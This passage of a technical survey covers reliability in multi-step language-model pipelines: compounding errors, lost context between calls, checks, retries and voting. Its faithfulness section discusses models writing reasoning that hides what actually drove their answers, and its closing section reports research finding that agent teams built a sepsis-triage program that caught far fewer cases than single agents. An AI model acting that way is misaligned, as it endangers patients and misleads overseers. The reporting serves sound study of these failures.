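Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. If a task has to succeed with probability s, the number of steps it can have is about

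H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

For an even chance of success, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes it feasible to complete tasks ten times as long, though the gain on a test of single steps is only 0.9 percentage points.

The model assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that errors are independent, and that no later step ever repairs a mistake. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, use a version that drops the first two assumptions:

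P(all steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each factor is the probability that a step is right, given that all the earlier ones were. The factors can differ a great deal from the average accuracy of a single step. If a model gets every step right on half the questions and 90 per cent of the steps right on the other half, its average is 95 per cent. For 20 steps, pⁿ predicts 36 per cent success, but the true figure is 56 per cent, because the easy questions never fail.

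### Why the error rate is not constant

Some critics of language models apply pⁿ to tokens. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens would almost never be right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens hardly matter. They cite measurements in which only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, and propose

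P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest. If 90 of the 1,000 tokens are key tokens with a 1 per cent error rate and the others are always right, the answer is correct 40 per cent of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k grows more slowly than the text and may stop growing altogether, in which case a longer answer need not be less reliable. They call their account a synthesis rather than a derivation, and the three quantities still await a joint measurement on one benchmark.

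The argument is less reassuring for a chain of calls. A controller often passes on only a name, a number or a short list, and most of that text matters. Five dependent calls may therefore contain at least five chances for a serious error, even if few of their tokens matter.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Even so, when answering without written reasoning, the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

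Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less prone to this effect.

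Reasoning models largely avoided the effect. When the researchers put many steps into one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a run of 196 dependent tool calls as further evidence against the pessimistic reading of pⁿ. The calls compute MD5, a function whose output is useless if any operation is wrong, and a vote on each operation makes the run reliable. Under the formula, a 50 per cent chance of completing 196 steps requires 99.65 per cent accuracy on each, so long chains are possible if their steps are accurate enough.

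### Whether early or late mistakes do more damage

An early mistake can affect more of the later steps, but the model also has more steps in which to correct it. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) took correct chains of thought that Qwen2.5-7B had written for GSM8K problems, inserted one error and had the model continue from there. In four-step solutions, a wrong number lowered accuracy by 14.6 points in the second step, 29.6 points in the third and 51.7 points in the last. In three-step solutions, changing a plus to a minus, or a multiplication to a division, lowered accuracy by 17.9 points in the second step and 56.8 points in the third.

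These figures need some caution because an appendix to the same paper gives nearly equal losses for wrong numbers at the three positions, between 59.9 and 61.7 points, and does not explain the discrepancy. An error in the last step also leaves the model almost nothing to write except the answer, so it has little chance to recover.

Other experiments suggest instead that early errors do more harm. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) changed the answer reached in the first reasoning step by 1 or 10 and found a substantial drop in final accuracy. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a chain, which led to wrong answers in 33.5, 27.4 and 22.5 per cent of cases respectively. Even after the latest of these errors, the model still had part of the chain to write, which may explain part of the difference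 from Zhang, Wu and colleagues' result. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) found that late errors did more harm than early ones, but it measured harm by how judges rated the reasoning, and judges may give more weight to what they read last.

In Jia and Mu's tests, the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of error. With the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, an inserted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K, 22.3 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. When they put the same kind of error, a wrong number, into harder arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5 per cent of those errors spread to the answer. On easy problems, the model mostly reached the right answer despite the wrong step.

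The model could do that because the question was still in its context. A later call in a pipeline may have nothing to check a wrong step against.

### How a true message can lose the problem

In a pipeline of two calls, the first might have to list the quantities in a problem and what the problem asks for. The second then solves the problem using only that list.

- *Problem.* Anna has 12 more stamps than Ben. Together they have 48. How many stamps does Ben have?
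- *List.* 12 stamps; 48 stamps; find the number of stamps Ben has.

Ben has 18 stamps, since 18 + 30 = 48 and 30 − 18 = 12. The second call cannot work this out, because the list omits the fact that 12 is a difference and 48 is a total. It might subtract 12 from 48 and return 36.

A different problem, in which Anna has 12 stamps and the two have 48 together, would produce exactly the same list, and its correct answer is 36. Even a more capable model could not tell from the list which problem it came from. The first call could prevent this by writing "Anna has 12 more than Ben; together they have 48". Alternatively, the controller could re-ground the second call, which means showing it the original problem along with the first call's output.

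### The decomposition tax

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much such omissions reduce accuracy. They tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems each from MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. In their main pipeline of four calls, the first lists the numerical quantities and the question, the second sets up the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

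Each model ran the pipeline in two versions. In the strict version, every call after the first received only the previous call's output. In the re-grounded version, those calls also received the original problem. Both versions used the same model, prompts for each call and output limit, so the researchers could attribute the difference in accuracy, which they call the decomposition tax, to what each call received.

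The largest tax was 40.5 points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. The table compares it with the three newest models tested.

| Model, on MATH-500 | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | Tax, in points | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 | 71.0% |

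The loss of accuracy was common as well as large. Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline, 17 did clearly worse on MATH-500, and 16 did clearly worse on GSM-Hard.

Re-grounding did not make the pipeline worth using on these problems. Where a single call had led the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding typically recovered about 63 per cent of the gap. Even with every call in the main pipeline re-grounded, a single call still beat it in most comparisons, and by 12 points on average. This fits Tran and Kiela's argument that a message can contain no more information about the answer than the context it came from.

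Re-grounding also makes prompts longer, and the extra length might itself improve accuracy. To test this, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo on GSM-Hard with three models. They gave the later calls a copy of the problem with the same layout and word count, but with blanks replacing all the words except at most one. The placebo added at least 60 per cent as many tokens as re-grounding did, and it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. Showing half of the words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three-quarters recovered only 15 to 40 per cent of it. The researchers had predicted a more proportional recovery, but a problem with a missing relation may be as unsolvable as one with no text.

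The placebo does not show what would happen if the strict pipeline could use the extra tokens for more reasoning or a second attempt, and the researchers did not test this.

### Asking for the relationships

In a shorter pipeline of three calls, Bu and colleagues varied only the instruction to one call. It asked either for the quantities and the question alone or also for "every relationship stated between them", and it asked for either a list or prose. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in points was:

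| What the call had to pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Asking for the relationships cut the tax on the list from 36.5 points to 7.0. It lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Prose also helped, perhaps because it is hard to restate a problem in sentences without saying how its quantities are related.

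Gemma-3-12B is an extreme case. Across the nine models, asking for relationships lowered the tax by an average of 6.3 points, and asking for prose lowered it by 5.2. The change adds only a few words to a prompt, though, and no extra call.

### Which call should see the problem again

Sometimes only one call has room for the original problem. The earliest call might seem the natural choice, since every later call depends on its output. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline whose first message restated the problem in full and whose second reduced it to a list.

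Re-grounding the call after the lossy message worked better than re-grounding the call before it, for all seven models on both datasets. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every call raised accuracy by 25.0 points, re-grounding only the call after the loss raised it by 23.5, and re-grounding only the call before the loss lowered it by 2.5. Re-grounding only the earlier call lowered accuracy for all seven models on MATH-500 and for three of them on GSM-Hard. It probably didn't help because that call already had a full restatement of the problem. Repeating the problem did not change the call's instruction, so it still produced an incomplete list.

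The researchers also proposed a more ambitious rule for predicting which call would lose accuracy. They expected a loss when a call received a condensed message and had to write an expression immediately. If the call could reason step by step, they expected it to reconstruct what was missing and lose nothing. Before running two new pipelines, they registered their predictions and set the number of failures that would refute the rule.

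The rule failed. One of the new pipelines contained two identical condensed messages. One went to a call that had to write expressions immediately, and the other went to a call that could reason. The table shows how many points each model gained on GSM-Hard when only one of these calls was given the problem again.

| Model | Call that had to write expressions | Call that could reason |
|---|---|---|
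| gemma-3-12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

In all four models, the call that could reason lost more when it wasn't given the problem, the opposite of the prediction. Of the four predictions that could decide between this rule and a simpler one, three failed and the researchers could not score the fourth. The loss may be largest in whichever call does most of the reasoning, but in this experiment that was also the call allowed to reason, so the two explanations can't be separated. Without a reliable rule, a developer has to give the problem back to one call at a time and measure the result.

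The tax may differ in size on other tasks. Both main datasets are mathematical, and on a simple task with letters, the tax was smaller in all four available comparisons, though these involved only two models. The strict pipeline is also unusually severe because each later call sees only the latest output, without the original problem, while least-to-most prompting carries every earlier answer forward.

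### A false figure in a four-call pipeline

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied what happens when a message between calls contains a mistake, whereas nobody inserted mistakes in the decomposition tax experiments. The pipeline in the Snowball study writes financial reports in four calls. The first extracts figures from a company's filings, which the other calls don't see. The second calculates changes and ratios, the third turns them into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth reviews the narrative for consistency.

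In the researchers' example, the first call gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3 per cent increase, the third produces a passage about "significant cost headwinds", and the fourth rates the analysis as sound. Each later call performs its own task, but the original figure becomes harder to recognise and check.

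The researchers altered 346 figures in the first call's output, changing amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then checked each call's output for the errors in two ways. GPT-4o judged the text without any sources. A program compared the numbers with reference values, including the first call's original output, so it had far more information than a user would.

| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
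|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came before the review, as figures were turned into calculations and then prose. Better judges found more of the errors at the start, and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0 per cent of them. But a plausible amount is hard to reject without the filing. The models found 71 to 98 per cent of the false percentages and only 49 to 86 per cent of the false dollar amounts.

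In a further experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a program checked the numbers after each of the first three calls and attached corrections for the next call. Singh and Pawar report that the chance that a false figure would get past the check rose from 24.6 per cent at the first check to 48.3 per cent at the second and 89.3 per cent at the third.

The last figure overstates how easily errors escape. The width of the published confidence intervals suggests that each rate is calculated from all 346 errors, although many had disappeared before the later checks. The researchers report how many false figures were still present at each point, which allows a rough correction.

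| Check | False figures still present | Caught | Published escape rate | Escape rate among those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After extraction | 96.8% | 75.4% | 24.6% | 22% |
| After calculation | 70.2% | 51.7% | 48.3% | 26% |
| After the narrative | 24.6% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 57% |

The corrected rate still more than doubles by the last check, but most of the increase comes when the calculations are turned into a narrative. The correction is approximate because a claim based on a false figure can remain in the text after the figure is gone.

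With checks after every call, 16.2 per cent of the false figures remained in the final report, compared with 60.7 per cent without checks and 58.4 per cent with one check at the end. The comparison favours the early checks, because no call followed the final check to correct the errors it reported. The experiment also didn't test the obvious alternative to checking every message, which is to let the reviewer read the filing.

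### When hiding context helps

A controller should not always show everything to every call. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a single call has a theoretical advantage only if its reasoning does not deteriorate as its context grows, and in practice it often does. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, models kept running totals less accurately when the history was longer and when it contained more mistakes, so a call that sees only the latest correct total may do better than one that sees the whole conversation.

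Wan and colleagues tested this on multi-hop questions. Their system, InfoQA, answers one sub-question per call, discards the reasoning and rewrites the question to include the new fact. For instance, it would replace "the person who wrote *Dune*" with "Frank Herbert". Each call still has access to the source text. The researchers ran InfoQA with Qwen3-14B on artificial questions with two to four hops and source texts of 500 to 10,000 tokens, and scored the answers by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

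| Method | Average | Source text of 500 tokens | Source text of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 73 | 98 | 43 |
| InfoQA, keeping the earlier reasoning | 78 | 98 | 56 |
| InfoQA | 86 | 98 | 76 |

With a short source text, dividing the question and hiding the earlier reasoning did not help. With an 8,000-token source, hiding the earlier reasoning added 20 points. The first row is not a matched comparison, because InfoQA makes more calls than a single chain. The other two rows, however, differ mainly in whether later calls see the earlier reasoning.

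InfoQA's remaining errors resemble the lost relation in the stamp problem. When the model rewrote the question, it sometimes dropped a date or a detail that distinguished two people with similar names, so later calls answered a slightly different question. Together with the decomposition tax, this suggests discarding old reasoning but keeping the original question and the evidence.

### Accuracy and faithfulness in decomposed reasoning

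Hiding the question can also make the written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better reflects the process that produced the answer. A model can write plausible steps even when something else, such as a hint from the user, determined its answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer only through the written steps, and as unfaithful when it can also take a direct path. Answering each sub-question in a separate call blocks the direct path for that call, because its input doesn't include the original prompt.

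Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether this makes a difference. They used a model related to Claude 1.3 and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, and compared three methods:

- *Chain of thought* writes ordinary reasoning in one completion.
- *Chain-of-thought decomposition* writes sub-questions and their answers in one completion, much like self-ask without interruptions.
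- *Factored decomposition* answers each sub-question in a separate call. A final call then sees the original question together with all the sub-questions and answers.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning, had the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer in the prompt, and the written steps did not mention the suggestion. A large drop in accuracy in this test therefore indicates unfaithful reasoning.

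| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful method on both tests, but it was 4.2 points less accurate than a chain of thought. It was still more accurate than direct answers after worked examples, which scored 79.7 per cent. Decomposition within one completion relied more on its written steps than a chain of thought did, but a wrong suggestion misled it more often.

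A different bias, making "A" the correct choice in every worked example, changed accuracy by less than three points with each of the three methods.

Some of the accuracy loss came from sub-questions that could not be answered without the original question. The model sometimes wrote one, received no useful answer and asked it again. Bu and colleagues note that the 3.8-point gap between the two kinds of decomposition combines the effects of two changes, since factored decomposition uses more calls and also hides the original question from some of them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test answering sub-questions in separate calls that could see the original question.

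The test with inserted mistakes also shows why faithfulness and accuracy can conflict. A method that relies on its written steps will repeat a mistake in them, so the 33.6 per cent that counts as evidence of factored decomposition's faithfulness is also a rate of error propagation. This reliance helps anyone who wants to inspect the reasoning, but it makes the accuracy of each step more important.

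Jia and Mu later pointed out that a model may keep its answer after an inserted mistake either because it ignored the step or because it noticed and corrected the mistake. Only ignoring the step suggests unfaithful reasoning. On GSM8K, the model they used to classify continuations labelled 94.5 per cent as silently ignoring the mistake and 1.6 per cent as openly correcting it. Across all their tasks, however, this split depended heavily on the classifying model's instructions. In a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, inserted mistakes spread to the answer less often. A low rate of changed answers in a reasoning model could therefore reflect better self-checking rather than less faithful reasoning.

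Re-grounding may reduce the faithfulness that separate calls provide. A call that sees the original problem can solve it afresh and ignore the message it received. This helps if the message is wrong, but it makes the earlier steps a poorer explanation of the answer. Bu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown. A developer who needs reasoning that people can audit could test for the effect by altering one intermediate answer and checking how often the final answer changes, with and without the original problem included in later calls.

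## Checking, voting and retrying single steps

In the previous section's pipelines, a later call usually had to use whatever the earlier call returned. A controller can instead make extra calls for one step before it moves on. It can check the result and retry if the check fails, or it can sample the step several times and take a vote. Either way, it keeps the steps that succeeded and doesn't have to restart the whole task.

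### Complete attempts and separate attempts

Suppose a task has two subproblems, which a model solves with probabilities a₁ and a₂. A complete attempt succeeds only if it solves both, so the chance that at least one of K complete attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − a₁a₂)ᴷ.

If the controller makes K attempts at each subproblem separately, the chance of finding a right answer to both is

[1 − (1 − a₁)ᴷ] × [1 − (1 − a₂)ᴷ].

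With a₁ = a₂ = 0.5 and four attempts, these come to 68 and 88 per cent. Separate attempts do better because one attempt may solve only the first subproblem and another only the second. Complete attempts waste both of those successes. The advantage grows with the number of subproblems:

| Subproblems, each solved half the time | Four complete attempts | Four separate attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
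| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 68% | 88% |
| 5 | 12% | 72% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 52% |

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that separate attempts have a higher chance of success than combined ones when K is at least 2 and the chance of solving each subproblem is strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that successes are independent and that the model does equally well on a subproblem whether it appears alone or in a combined prompt.

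The two columns don't necessarily use the same amount of compute. Separate calls repeat the instructions, and a later subproblem may need earlier answers in its prompt. The figures also measure coverage, so the controller still has to identify the right answers, and checking them takes more compute.

### Retrying until a result passes a check

Liu and colleagues analyse a simple procedure for a task with N steps:

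1. The controller generates a candidate for the next step from the last result it kept.
2. It checks the candidate. If the candidate passes, the controller keeps it and goes on to the next step.
3. If the candidate fails, the controller discards it and tries again from the same kept result.
4. If R candidates in a row fail, the controller gives up on the whole task.

Let ρ be the highest probability, at any step, that the check rejects a candidate, and let α be the highest probability that a candidate is wrong even though it passed. Both apply as long as all the earlier results are right. The probability of completing every step with only right results is then at least

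[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

The first factor is the chance that a candidate passes before the attempts run out, and the second is the chance that a candidate that passes is right. Retries improve only the first. Suppose that of 100 candidates for a step, 50 fail the check, 45 are right and pass, and 5 are wrong and pass. Then ρ is 50 per cent and α is 5 ÷ 50, or 10 per cent. One attempt gives a right result 45 per cent of the time, two attempts 68 per cent and three 79 per cent. No number of attempts can raise this above 90 per cent, because a tenth of the candidates that pass are wrong.

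In Liu and colleagues' example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all candidates, and at most 0.02 per cent of those that pass are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the bound is just above 95.6 per cent. The cap allows up to 1,200 attempts in total, but the average step takes fewer than two, so the expected total is under 200. The next table varies the cap and adds a less precise check.

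| Attempts allowed per step | Bound with α = 0.02% | Bound with α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 2% |
| 8 | 66% | 25% |
| 12 | 96% | 36% |
| 20 | 98% | 37% |

With the more precise check, a run will almost certainly fail with a cap of 5 but probably succeed with a cap of 12. Raising the cap also increases the expected total from about 59 attempts to about 198, mainly because most runs with a cap of 5 stop early. Beyond that, only a better check or a better generator helps.

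To guarantee success over N steps with probability 1 − δ, the share of passing results that are wrong, α, has to be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For a 95 per cent chance over 100 steps, that is 0.05 per cent, or about one wrong result in every 1,950 that pass. This is a worst case, since a later step may repair an earlier mistake, but the evaluator accuracies reported earlier fall far short of it. Suppose a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and the check passes 95 per cent of right results and rejects 90 per cent of wrong ones. About 1.2 per cent of the results that pass are then wrong, so the guaranteed chance of success over 100 steps is only 31 per cent. With no check, it would be 0.003 per cent.

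A controller can make the check stricter by running it three times and accepting a result only if all three verdicts are favourable. If the verdicts were independent, the share of passing results that are wrong would fall to 0.013 per cent, and the limit for 100 steps would rise to 99 per cent. Repeated verdicts from one model usually share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Requiring all three also rejects more correct results, 14 per cent here instead of 5.

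If each attempt costs at most g, including its checks, and passes with probability at least h, the expected cost of the task is roughly proportional to N · g ÷ h. Longer tasks need more precise checks, which can raise g or lower h. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, requiring repeated verdicts to be unanimous eventually makes the cost grow faster than N log N, while taking the majority verdict can keep growth at about that rate.

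### Experiments with paired problems

Liu and colleagues also tested eight reasoning models on 250 pairs of MATH-500 problems. When one completion had to answer both problems, the models succeeded on 8.2 per cent of the pairs with one attempt. With the most attempts (32 for one model and 128 for the others), at least one completion was fully correct for 33.3 per cent of the pairs.

The researchers then split the task into two stages. The controller generated several answers to the first problem, kept some, and continued from each of those to the second problem. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers varied what the second prompt included.

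| Included from the first problem | Second problem solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2% |
| The answer | 57.2% |
| The reasoning and the answer | 58.3% |

The 21-point gain when an answer was passed on is not strong evidence for reusing results, because the second problem did not depend on the first and the second call did not need the answer. The prompts also had different instructions, so the gain may have come from the wording. Liu and colleagues say that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the retained answer, and that a difference of 1.1 points does not show whether adding the reasoning helps.

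The scores also count a correct second answer even when the first was wrong, and they include cases in which the controller continued although no first answer met the selection rule. They can't be compared with the 33.3 per cent for complete attempts, which required both answers to be right. Each stage also had its own limit of 10,240 tokens, while a complete attempt had to fit both answers into 10,240 tokens.

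None of these experiments tested the retry bound, which assumes that attempts at a step are independent and that the controller stops when they run out. If the controller tells the model why a candidate failed, the attempts are no longer independent and need a separate analysis. The bound also applies to everything the controller passes on, but checking the final number doesn't verify the reasoning kept alongside it. Liu and colleagues add that when complete solutions are already reliable, checking every step may use more computation than it saves.

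Their arithmetic tests show that two steps with similarly low first-attempt accuracy can benefit very differently from the same number of retries, so it is worth measuring a step before deciding to retry it. The smallest DeepSeek model solved 8 per cent of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98 per cent within 32 attempts. It solved none of the base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits, even after 32 attempts.

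### Voting until one answer is ahead by k

When no good check exists, the controller can compare several samples of the same step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use a rule they call first-to-ahead-by-k in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The controller keeps sampling a step until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, it accepts an answer if the first three samples agree. If they split two to one, the leading answer needs at least two more votes.

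Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer. The vote then selects the right one with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.9, this gives 90 per cent with k = 1, 98.8 per cent with k = 2 and 99.9 per cent with k = 3. Voting can thus reduce the share of accepted results that are wrong, which retries cannot do, but only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. The same condition applies to votes on whole answers.

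All s steps have to be right, so the probability of completing the task is the probability of getting one step right, raised to the power s. The next table lists the smallest k that gives at least a 95 per cent probability of completing a task of 1,048,575 steps. Each step takes about k ÷ (2p − 1) samples on average.

| Accuracy of one sample | Smallest k | Samples per step | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
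| 90% | 8 | 10.0 | 10.5 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |

The required k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, a task a hundred times as long would need k = 4 instead of 3. The expected cost therefore grows in proportion to s · ln(s), only slightly faster than s.

Voting becomes much more expensive if each call performs several steps. A call gets all m steps right with probability pᵐ, so calls rarely agree on a long sequence. For the same k, the expected cost rises by a factor of about 1 ÷ pᵐ⁻¹. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the factor is 2.7 for blocks of 100 steps and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

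### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. They report that when earlier tests asked reasoning models for the complete list of moves, the models' success rate fell to zero after about five or six disks.

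The MAKER system makes each move in a separate call. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the controller puts both into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so it stays short and a smaller model is good enough.

The researchers first estimated the accuracy and cost of several models on a random sample of steps. Small models without extended reasoning made about as few errors as some reasoning models and cost less. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, with k = 3, which they estimated saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, would have been even cheaper, but its hosting service was less reliable.

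MAKER also discards suspicious responses before counting the votes, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. It rejects any response that exceeds 750 tokens or doesn't follow the required format, and samples again. Around 10 per cent of responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 per cent of shorter ones. Long responses were too rare to affect average accuracy much. The main benefit of discarding them was removing errors that tended to occur together.

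Such errors are dangerous because voting relies on wrong answers being rare at every step. If errors were independent, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when a program tried to repair badly formatted responses, and lower when the controller discarded them.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It sampled each step at least three times, so it made more than 3.1 million calls. Nearly all of these came in the first three rounds of sampling, because the number of steps that needed more rounds fell rapidly, though one step took 18. The votes on a step can run in parallel, but each move depends on the position left by the one before. If every call took two seconds, the run would take about 24 days even with parallel voting.

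### What the puzzle leaves out

The Tower of Hanoi is unusually well suited to this method. The prompt already contains the strategy, so no call requires planning. The number of steps is fixed, and a short description of the disks is enough input for the next call. At each step only one move follows the strategy, so a program can count votes by exact matching. The researchers could also calculate the correct position at any point, which let them measure the model's accuracy before the full run.

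A short conventional program can print the same list of moves almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say their aim was to test reliability over many steps. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the result as executing a known plan and leaves planning to future research. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had some calls propose ways to divide a task and others vote on the proposals, and they report promising results on multiplying large numbers. It is still unclear how many useful tasks can be divided into steps that a model usually gets right.

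*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites MAKER as an example of combining small steps with cross-checks. It describes MAKER as similar to its own model only in structure, because the model assumes deterministic checks while MAKER relies on random samples.

### Steps that most votes get wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the same approach on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red and n blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player has to swap the two groups by sliding and jumping pieces. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13, far fewer than a million. The prompt again included the strategy, and each call made one move.

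On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 per cent at every step, which fits the success of voting there. In Checkers Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most steps but got a few wrong more than half the time. As with whole answers, voting makes such steps worse if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. One wrong step can ruin the whole solution because later calls cannot return to it.

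Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they disagree, the model writes out sequences of eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The controller discards any sequence that conflicts with the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move. Starting earlier can help because the model can find a hard position easier to get right when it reaches it from an earlier one than when it starts there. The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the puzzle.

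| Model | n | One sample per step | Voting, k = 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle at n = 16 but none at n = 15, so its failures depended on particular positions rather than on the number of moves, which is higher at n = 16. For o4-mini at n = 13, LEAD used about 7.0 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, it used 43.5 million, about 21 times as many as voting.

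Cheaper remedies may exist. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so a vote among several models might get some of them right. Many of the errors were also simple to describe. On its hardest steps, o4-mini usually left one piece out of a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 added an extra blue piece. Ordinary code could detect both mistakes by counting the pieces. Rejecting those boards before the vote would often leave the right answer with the most votes, as long as the model sometimes produced it.

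Pushkin and Abbé did not test this, because they wanted to measure what the models could do without tools. Their voting baseline also lacked MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious responses. They doubt that this rule would catch errors the model makes consistently, but a rule that counted pieces would not depend on the model's confidence.

### Mutual critique in teams of agents

Checking each step is enough for these puzzles because a series of correct moves always produces a correct solution. But in a software project, every part can work as specified while the finished program does harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of agents can behave less ethically than a single agent running the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause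 and tested whether having agents review one another's work would help.

In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Either a single agent did the whole job or a project manager divided it among eight coders. Teams running Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent with the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for two other Claude models.

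The researchers added review in three ways: each coder had a dedicated reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. A coder could not finish a subtask until the reviewer approved it. None of the three reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers prompted reviewers to test how each part affected the safety of the whole system.

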